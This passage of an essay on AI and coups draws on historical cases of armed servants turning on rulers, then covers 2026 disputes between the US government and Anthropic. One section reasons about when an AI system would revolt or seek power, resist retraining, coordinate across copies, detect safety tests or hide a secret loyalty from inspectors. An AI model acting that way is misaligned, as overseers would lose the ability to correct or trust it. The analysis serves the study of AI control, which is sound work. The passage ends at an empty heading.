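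These replies are untested until someone builds the safeguards and measures the delay. But the objection applies to some uses of AI much more than others. China gains little if an American prison or tax office takes an extra day to check whether an order is legal. A ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home does not weaken an army fighting abroad. Many of the measures against a coup restrict how a government treats its own people, so foreign competition is a poor reason to drop them.

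The objection is much stronger for weapons that have to react in seconds, and for the AI research that determines which country has the best models. Those are also the areas where a secret loyalty or a shared fault would do the most damage. Forethought's researchers accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, because they think many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A war scare could provide that opportunity by giving a leader a respectable reason to demand faster weapons with fewer checks.

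## What rulers who relied on armed servants kept and lost

Second suppliers, approval rules and off-switches are worthwhile only if depending on a powerful servant is dangerous. Rulers have depended on armed servants for most of recorded history. Some kept control for generations, while others lost it within weeks of a victory their servants had won.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler who builds an army strong enough to protect him risks a coup, but a weaker army leaves him exposed to everyone else. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev report in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

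They also think the usual account leaves out the enemies a general inherits from the ruler if he seizes power. Mali's army, for example, overthrew the president in March 2012 and then had to fight the same Tuareg rebels he had been fighting. A general who doubts he can beat those enemies has less reason to seize power.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler picks a general and gives him troops, the general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is left in charge faces an outside threat. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the total strength, so if the general's army has a strength of 3 and the ruler's guards have a strength of 1, a coup succeeds three times in four. Being ruler is worth 1, and being dead or in prison is worth 0. Suppose, as they do in their illustrations, that a loyal general's position is worth 0.25 and that attempting a coup lowers his payoff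 by 0.30.

| What the general can expect | Outside threat of strength 1 | Outside threat of strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| If he stays loyal | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| If he attempts a coup and the ruler has guards | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| If he attempts a coup and the ruler has no guards | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The general does better by rebelling when the threat is weak (0.75 × 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.26). He stays loyal when it is strong, because he would probably lose the country soon after winning it. But if the ruler has no guards, the general rebels in both cases. McMahon and Slantchev never set the guards' strength at zero, so their more reassuring results apply to rulers who have some independent means of enforcement.

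McMahon and Slantchev's model predicts no coups when the ruler and the general both know how large the threat is. The ruler hires the most capable general available, preferably from a group that does well under the regime, and keeps the army small enough that he stays loyal, which may leave the country badly defended. McMahon and Slantchev reject the common belief that dictators prefer incompetent officers. They traced 27 of Iraq's senior commanders after the war with Iran ended in 1988 and found that Saddam Hussein had kept or promoted 19 of them. This is only one regime, and they could not find out what happened to four of the men, but the finding is evidence against the idea that Saddam feared talented officers.

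Coups occur in the model when only the general knows how large the threat is. A ruler who thinks it is small provides too few troops to stop the enemy, but also too few for the general to overthrow her. If she provides more because she thinks the threat is large, and she is wrong, the general uses them against her. An armed servant is therefore dangerous when he also knows more than the ruler about the threats she faces. A government would face the same danger if it relied on one supplier's AI both to fight its enemies and to assess them.

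Other researchers put more weight on pay. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, Besley and Robinson (2010) treat control of the army as part of how a state gets a monopoly of violence. In their theory, as McMahon and Slantchev summarise it, a ruler whose country is bitterly divided over public spending can't credibly promise to keep paying soldiers well, so he keeps the army small. McMahon and Slantchev object that this theory can't explain why coups happen, since it predicts none, though their own model has the same problem until they add ignorance about the threat. Still, Besley and Robinson are right that a servant's loyalty depends on what he expects to receive later, and a ruler strong enough to break promises has trouble making believable ones. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by rebels last unusually long partly because leaders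 and commanders who fought a long war together can believe each other's promises to share power.

An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it may not try very hard to prevent one. He expects such an army to be loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone at the top, including the officers.

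### A condition for obedience

A simpler condition captures most of this. A servant obeys if

value of loyalty ≥ *p* × prize − (1 − *p*) × penalty

where *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds. The right-hand side is what a revolt is worth on average. Measure everything from a zero point at which the servant leaves with nothing, and suppose that loyalty is worth 20, the prize 100 and the penalty 50.

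| Chance that revolt succeeds | What revolt is worth | What the servant does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 − 45 = −35 | Obeys, since loyalty is worth 20 |
| 0.6 | 60 − 20 = 40 | Revolts |

The servant changes sides once *p*, his chance of winning, passes about 0.47. If *p* is 0.6, the ruler can restore obedience by doubling either the value of loyalty or the penalty. If it is 0.9, he would have to raise the value of loyalty from 20 to 85, or the penalty from 50 to 700, because threats do little to deter a servant who expects to win.

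Dependence affects this condition only by changing its terms. If the servant guards the palace as well as the border, *p* goes up. If the ruler can't punish the servant without disarming himself, the servant will expect a smaller penalty. A ruler who needs an army for foreign wars but has other troops at home may depend heavily on that army and still be safe.

Someone then has to guard the other troops. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He says that rules are successfully enforced when breaking them is less attractive than keeping them, which is the general form of the obedience condition. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, but Hurwicz thinks there are several ways to end it. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some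 people are honest and powerful enough to keep others in line. Voters can dismiss the officials at the top, and three guards can watch one another in a circle.

Hurwicz admits that the circle of three guards works only if being watched makes a guard behave. It also fails if the guards agree to share the treasure. His better answer to the cynics is the case of a bribery ring whose members passed part of the money up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials broke up the ring with a sting operation, apparently because the arrests would help their careers, so no one in the chain had to be especially virtuous.

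Rulers use a version of the circle when they set other armed forces beside the army, a practice researchers call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied it using sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries. She found that it makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, but does not stop soldiers from attempting them. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview about her later book, she adds that a rival force can provoke a coup by angering the army, and makes an attempt more likely to turn into civil war. In the condition, a second force lowers *p* but can also lower the value of loyalty.

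### Egypt and Milan

Historians write more about mutinies than about quiet service, so famous cases can show how rulers lost control but not how often it happened.

Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240, built his power on slave soldiers called mamluks. He bought them young, mostly from the Kipchak Turks of the steppe, and trained them as elite cavalry. They had no families in Egypt and owed their careers to him. They were still loyal when he died in November 1249, after a crusading army under Louis IX of France had invaded. They helped defeat the crusaders and capture Louis in April 1250.

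By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived from Hasankeyf, in what is now Turkey, to take the throne. He gave posts to the followers he had brought with him and threatened his father's officers. On 2 May 1250, less than a month after the victory, a group of mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

Al-Salih had depended on these soldiers at least as much as his son Turanshah did. But they had less to gain from loyalty once Turanshah began replacing them, and they had just removed the outside threat. Turanshah's own followers were too few to protect him. His relatives in Syria had an army, but he died before it could help him, and the mamluks defeated it in early 1251.

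Milan relied on a contractor, the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza. When the last Visconti duke died in 1447 without a legitimate son, the citizens declared a republic. They were at war with Venice and hired Sforza, who was married to the duke's daughter. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448. A month later he changed sides, and Venice agreed to support his claim to Milan. He blockaded the city until hunger caused a revolt, and in early 1450 he became its duke.

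The republic's other captains gave it little protection, because they were mercenaries too and Sforza could buy them. One of them, Carlo Gonzaga, went over to him in 1449. Sforza also had an enemy state ready to pay him if he left Milan's service, an option the mamluks lacked in Egypt. McMahon and Slantchev open their paper with Machiavelli's warning that a mercenary captain will either oppress his employer or, if he is no good, ruin him by losing. Milan faced both dangers, because it could not beat Venice without a captain who was good enough to take Milan itself.

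### The Janissaries, with and without a rival force

The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultans' standing infantry. For centuries the state filled their ranks by taking boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converting them to Islam and raising them to serve the sultan. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government cannot do too much harm to the population its security forces come from. Recruiting foreign or conquered boys let rulers get around that limit for a long time.

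In 1621 the young sultan Osman II led a disappointing campaign against Poland and blamed the Janissaries. The next spring he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, and a rumour spread that he meant to raise a new army in the provinces to replace them. The rumour was enough to set off a revolt in May 1622. The Janissaries and the palace cavalry deposed him and put his uncle Mustafa back on the throne. Osman had no other troops in the capital that could save him, and he died a prisoner a day or two later.

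The Janissaries left the Ottoman dynasty in place and went on serving its sultans. A new sultan paid them a bonus and knew they could depose him if he attempted reform. A ruler in this position keeps his title and most of his daily authority, but his servants have a veto over any plan to replace them.

A force separate from the Janissaries did not help until a sultan was willing to use it. Selim III raised a European-style army, the New Order, in the 1790s. When troops attached to the Janissaries rebelled in 1807, he disbanded the New Order instead of sending it against them. He lost the throne anyway, and his successor had him killed the following year.

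Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, spent eighteen years preparing. He placed allies among the Janissaries' own officers, won over senior religious scholars and built up a loyal artillery corps. He then announced a new European-style unit in 1826. The Janissaries revolted in June, as they had against Osman. This time gunners shelled their barracks, thousands of Janissaries died, and Mahmud abolished the corps.

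The Janissaries faced the same threat of replacement in 1622 and 1826, and the main difference was in *p*. Mahmud had also raised the penalty, because he could now punish the whole corps without leaving himself undefended in the capital. But his new army was not ready when Russia attacked in 1828, which contributed to the Ottomans' defeat by the autumn of 1829. In the terms used for AI suppliers, Mahmud had enough independent capacity to stop the Janissaries but not enough to replace them at once.

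### A company with its own army

The East India Company is the closest match to a frontier AI developer, because it was a private business with shareholders and lobbyists, and the government needed it. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers. From 1767 it paid the British Treasury £400,000 a year, and its trade brought in large customs revenues. Many members of Parliament owned its shares.

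Parliament was able to take more control of the East India Company when the company ran out of money. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which set up a governor-general and a court in Bengal. A stronger bill in 1783 passed the Commons but failed in the Lords after the company campaigned against it and King George III made his opposition known. A milder law the next year put the company's political and military business under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business in 1833.

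The East India Company never turned its army on Britain. The army was thousands of miles away, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea in between. Britain also kept its own regiments in India. The company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where they were subject to Parliament's laws, and Parliament had to renew the company's charter every twenty years. A revolt would almost certainly have failed, and the people who would have had to order it had a great deal to lose.

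Parliament controlled the company firmly but had much less control over what the company's men did in Britain's name in India. A letter took around six months to reach Calcutta. The 1784 law condemned schemes of conquest, but the company's governors carried on conquering, and London usually found out afterwards and kept the territory.

The company then lost control of its own servants. In May 1857 Indian soldiers of its Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, and the revolt spread across northern India. British regiments put it down with the help of Indian troops who had stayed loyal, many of them from the Punjab. In 1858 Parliament took India away from the company, 85 years after the first serious attempt to regulate the company. The Crown took over its officials and soldiers, though thousands of European soldiers chose to leave. The government had seen the danger of letting one army hold most of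 the guns, so it paid for a separate British force. It kept roughly one British soldier in India for every two Indian ones and put most of the artillery in British hands.

### Wagner's mutiny

Wagner was a Russian private military company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. President Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid it 86 billion roubles in one year. Wagner led the long assault on Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Russia claimed to have captured the city in May 2023, and Wagner then handed its positions there to regular troops. In June the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Signing would have ended Prigozhin's independence, and he refused.

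On the night of 23 June Prigozhin's men crossed into Russia and occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. A column set off for Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. The next day, when the column was by his account about 200 kilometres from the capital, Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned back. The authorities dropped the charges and let Wagner's fighters join the army, go home or move to Belarus. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August.

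Putin had several separate forces, including the regular army, the national guard and the security service. Few of their units fought the column on the ground, and hardly any joined it. Paine's point about armies that stand aside fits these 24 hours better than any picture of loyal guards rallying to the ruler. The existence of those forces did not deter Prigozhin, but it probably limited what he could hope for, since his men could not have held Moscow unless others came over to them. (He said he wanted to remove the military leadership and was not attempting a coup.)

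Putin could also do without Wagner by then. If the mutiny had come during the fight for Bakhmut, he would have had to choose between punishing Wagner and keeping it at the front. He gave the fighters soft terms, which separated them from Prigozhin. The terms made obedience attractive to the men again, so Putin could leave Prigozhin with few people to command.

In Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Russia, the armed servants rebelled when they learned that the ruler meant to replace or absorb them. Each force had served for years while the ruler depended on it, and the danger came when he tried to reduce that dependence. Mahmud survived because he had the other troops on his side before he announced his plan.

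### The terms for a company

A frontier developer has no soldiers, so its chance of overthrowing a government today is close to zero. It is much more likely to refuse service or insist on its own conditions. In that case, the prize is the developer getting its way in a dispute, and *p* is the chance that the government gives in.

Loyalty is worth less to an AI developer than it was to a Janissary, who had only one employer. A developer earns most of its money outside government and can survive losing a government contract, as Sforza could survive losing his contract with Milan. Some of its staff and customers may also think better of it for refusing the government.

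The penalty can be severe, because directors live at known addresses and a state can ruin a firm without using force. But it deters only if the company expects the state to impose it. In the earlier example, if the government has a 40% chance of giving in and the penalty is 50, refusing is worth 40 − 30 = 10, and the company complies because loyalty is worth 20. If the company thinks there is only an even chance that officials would carry out the punishment, because their own offices run on its models, the expected penalty falls to 25. Refusing is then worth 40 − 15 = 25, and the company refuses. Dependence has changed the outcome even though the law and the company's motives are the same. For a foreign developer, the penalty is smaller from the start.

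### The terms for an AI system

The condition assumes a servant that compares the two sides, which many AI systems may never do. In an essay series on the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI system would seek power in the way people fear only if it made plans, cared about their consequences and looked far enough ahead for power to be useful. He thinks developers are on course to build such systems because companies want AI that can run long projects, but he also expects that systems lacking one of these properties could do a lot of useful work.

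Carlsmith uses nearly the same terms for a system that does make the comparison. The system weighs how satisfied it is with obeying against how much it wants the prize, how likely it is to succeed and how much it dislikes failing. He also includes inhibition, which the simple condition leaves out. Inhibition is the system's reluctance to do what a revolt would require, such as lying or hurting people. An honest officer has it too, but preventing a revolt by AI may depend on it more.

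The reason is that an AI system may not fear penalties. Prison would not deter it, and the threat of being switched off might not either. If the penalty in the earlier example is zero, the servant revolts once *p* passes 0.20 instead of 0.47. Suppose that training gives the system an inhibition worth 30, which it would have to overcome whether or not the revolt worked. The threshold then rises to 0.50, slightly above the 0.47 that punishment achieved. Carlsmith warns, though, that inhibition weakens as a system becomes more capable, because a system with many possible routes to power can look for one that its inhibitions don't cover. Aversion to failure also matters little when success is nearly certain, which is why deterring the servant at *p* = 0.9 would have taken a penalty of 700.

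Copying changes *p* because thousands of copies of one model may reach the same conclusion from the same facts without discussing it, whereas each mamluk officer who considered killing Turanshah had to wonder what the others would do. De Bruin found that rival forces defeat coups mainly because some soldiers resist, and Hurwicz's circle requires guards with separate interests. If all three guards are copies of one model, the ruler effectively has one guard. Different models would help more if they do act against each other, which experiments would need to test. Copying also weakens the penalty, because deleting one copy does little to set back the system's goals if the remaining copies share them.

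Paine's doubt about competent armies also applies to AI. Officers fight for a ruler when they expect to share his fate. A model's weights work just as well for a conqueror, so a system whose only goal was to keep operating would have little reason to defend one government over another.

A state can retrain an AI system to value obedience more, be less ambitious or have stronger inhibitions, without paying it more or threatening it. Sultans could not do this to their soldiers, so they tried to get the same result by taking boys from their families and raising them as soldiers. Al-Salih's mamluks learned loyalty to him but not to his son. A developer may likewise end up with a model that has learned to please its testers but not to obey the government that bought it.

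A system that tries to preserve its present goals also has a reason to avoid being retrained, as the Janissaries had a reason to stop Osman's new army. But the state, unlike Osman, can restore an older version, or put copies of the system through thousands of staged opportunities to revolt before trusting one with a real weapon. The tests are less informative if the system can detect them. In most countries, however, the developer does the retraining and holds the older versions, so a government that wants to change how its AI system weighs obedience has to get the developer to do it.

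## Whether a government can act against a developer it relies on

In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic while its armed forces were using the company's models. The first dispute, over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, reached a crisis in February and was still before the courts in late November. In the second, in June, officials made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, then let it restore them within three weeks. The obedience condition implies that a company may refuse a government that relies on it too much to punish it. Anthropic refused a demand in February and obeyed an order in June, so the two disputes are a rough test of that idea.

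### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that blocked some requests about cybersecurity and biology. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of those safeguards, only to invited organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon used Fable 5 to get information on how to conduct a cyberattack, and that this led to the government's order. DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on Amazon's board. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, so the warning seems to have come from a business partner rather than a government inspector.

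At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, including Fable 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the letter gave no details of officials' concern. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had a script send Fable 5 a message once a minute that evening. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, so customers had at most that much notice.

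The directive was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut out everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, explains why sorting users by nationality would have been hard. Many people never log in to Claude but use a sales tool or coding program that sends it requests in the background, and staff in several countries may share that tool. Access by a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, so an American firm with one French engineer could have put Anthropic in breach. Anthropic could perhaps have built nationality checks in a few weeks, but it had to comply that day.

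Anthropic thought the danger was slight. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that this had found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence, so outsiders had little to judge by.

The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order letting officials vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if developers volunteered. Export controls gave officials the power to compel developers, which the order did not. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the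 first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5. Accounts differ on who got it. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which refers to "certain trusted partners", and a company statement that describes them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the recipients as "select government organizations". The first account is probably right because it draws on the letter and the statement, though some of the defenders may have worked for the government.

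Fable 5 stayed off until officials lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic made it available again the next day, and access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds returned soon afterwards. In return, the company added safeguards that block more cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

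Some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and was worse at coding than before. Anthropic admitted that some routine coding tasks would go to the weaker model and said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. So within 18 days, without a new law or court case, the government had changed a product used worldwide.

The order in which access returned suggests that officials cared about the loss. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had been using Mythos models to look for weaknesses in software. The first people to get Mythos 5 back were those who defend networks and infrastructure, the work the government had most reason to want done.

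### What it did to users and governments abroad

Every customer outside the United States lost both models at once and could appeal only to a company that was following an order. The harm was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Neither Greenberg Traurig nor Wingrove and Metz names a foreign government that lost a service, and few ministries could have come to need Fable 5 so quickly. However, Greenberg Traurig warned that some software automatically adopts the latest model, so some offices may have depended on it without choosing to.

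A foreign customer who wanted to switch to OpenAI's newest model would also have had trouble. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, and on 26 June it said the first users would be partners whom the US government had approved. General release followed in July. A government in Europe or Asia could therefore lose access to both American companies' models because of decisions made in Washington. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such governments now have a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or find less restrictive partners.

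A longer suspension of the older Claude models would have done far more damage, because foreign offices had had time to build their work around them. Nothing in the June episode suggests that the US government would have needed more than one letter to bring about such a suspension.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the facts agreed by both sides in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

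That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to. Both had been in its terms for the Pentagon from the start. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

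Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word, or on someone to complain if it didn't. Officials nevertheless saw the restrictions as a veto. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

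On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He added that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

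### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Hegseth never carried out this second threat, so one can only infer how well it would have worked. Compulsion could have removed the contract terms immediately, because changing them required no engineering. Refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude would have been harder to remove. The California court found that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, and that the company has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon would therefore have needed Anthropic's engineers to cooperate for months. If Amodei was right that Claude was too unreliable to choose targets alone, a legal order could not have made it reliable enough.

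The threat also weakened the Pentagon's case in court, where Judge Rita Lin, like Amodei, found it inconsistent with the designation. The Pentagon produced no evidence that it had sincerely believed Anthropic was both essential and dangerous. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

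### Stopping in a day, replacing in months

Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving his own department for up to six months.

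How fast each office left Claude is a fair guide to how much it depended on it.

| Who stopped using a Claude model | How long it took |
|---|---|
| All customers of Fable 5 (June) | Under five hours |
| General Services Administration and the federal personnel office | The same day |
| Treasury | About a week |
| Pentagon | 180 days allowed, with about two-thirds of the change complete by June |

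Health department officials announced that they would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department had apparently not listed its dependencies or possible alternatives before the order came.

The Pentagon kept using Claude in its war with Iran even though it had just excluded Anthropic as a supplier. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, from late March, cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* also described Claude as in use in the conflict in April. Neither article indicates how many strikes would have failed or been delayed without Claude.

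According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through moving to other companies' systems, and that OpenAI's and Google's models were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. He had written the memo that justified excluding Anthropic, so he had reason to make the change sound easy. At the same pace from mid-June, the Pentagon would have finished in early August. MeriTalk gives the deadline for removing all Anthropic software as 29 September, although 180 days from the removal order of 5 March would be 1 September. In late August MeriTalk was still citing Michael's June figure. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the removal as still going on in late September. The last third probably took longer than the first two, which would make sense if staff began with the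 easier systems.

The six months look reasonable once the alternative is worked out. Suppose that substitutes take over Claude's work at a steady rate and finish after *T* weeks. If the Pentagon removes Claude on the first day, it loses all of that work at first and none by the end, or

*T*/2

weeks of it in total. With *T* at 26, that is 13 weeks of whatever Claude did, in the middle of a war. The phase-out avoided that loss, but it left the Pentagon using a model for up to half a year after officials had declared that its maker might sabotage it.

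### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that use similar terms for the danger but define it differently. Challenges under one law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law in a federal trial court in California, so two sets of judges considered the same events.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
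|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
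| Result | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by 2–1 (25 September) |

Both laws let the Pentagon bar a contractor without the usual steps, but only if the secretary finds that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Neither law covers everything that Trump and Hegseth announced. Section 3252 allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. It does not authorize the ban in Hegseth's post, which would stop a firm that makes boots for the army from buying Claude for its accountants. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no statutory authority for this ban and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote.

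### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

The Pentagon's only explanation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that it could do neither, because once the company has delivered a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, and the copy doesn't change on its own. The Pentagon offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. It then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future model before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it, and had not shown that its tests were inadequate.

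That is a good answer to the government's weak case, but it leaves open whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a secret loyalty in an AI system. The Pentagon failed to prove that its tests would miss one, but they still might. In Forethought's coup scenario, military inspectors test the systems they buy and miss a secret loyalty.

Lin held that, under the law, an adversary who subverts a system is someone who acts covertly, and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Hegseth was also required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

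Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The government had accepted the company's two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. Amodei published a statement refusing the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, and the sanctions came a day later, with a post from Hegseth about "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Finally, Lin found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before imposing the sanctions, although a short conversation could have cleared up the mistake about remote access.

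Her ruling protects a company against punishment but does little to protect its sales. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and her March order had not required it to keep using Claude. The government also won on a few points, including the claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). They also thought Anthropic had raised substantial objections and would likely suffer some irreparable harm.

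In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the Associated Press reports. They did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic lacked the bad motive that the other law requires.

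Katsas argued that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its terms through training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He noted that trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing what some government users asked. In the one such case that Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had treated what seems to be the same episode as a question from one unnamed executive, after which Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

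The majority accepted that the Pentagon could want a "clean break" and did not have to take the less intrusive route of going through its systems one at a time. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges also doubted that the label had done much harm, because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. The judges thought the government had needed to act quickly and could hear the company's objections afterwards.

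Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malice, so it should cover only deception and subversion of the same kind. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but their conclusions about speech conflict. Katsas thought the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after years of Amodei's essays showed that it was not punishing his opinions. Lin thought it showed that officials would have made a deal once they had punished the company in public. The dates give Katsas some support, because Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied it to the contract. But while a contract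 dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop the Pentagon's caterers from using it.

### What the Washington ruling does to other suppliers

America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the government's best argument, that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is close to the definition of independent enforcement capacity, and it correctly describes the Pentagon's position.

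The same is true of every other supplier. National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, officials could designate a software company because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Rao used the same phrase about AI at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. By replacing Anthropic, the Pentagon got suppliers that accept its contract terms, which makes a refusal less likely, but those suppliers can still change their models.

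The ruling also affects law-following AI, which depends on training models to refuse illegal orders. If a company sold the Pentagon such a model, a secretary who objected to the refusals could describe that training as manipulation and exclude the company. This would strengthen a president's control over suppliers and weaken one of the proposed protections against a president. Congress could prevent this by requiring such training.

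### The request for a rehearing

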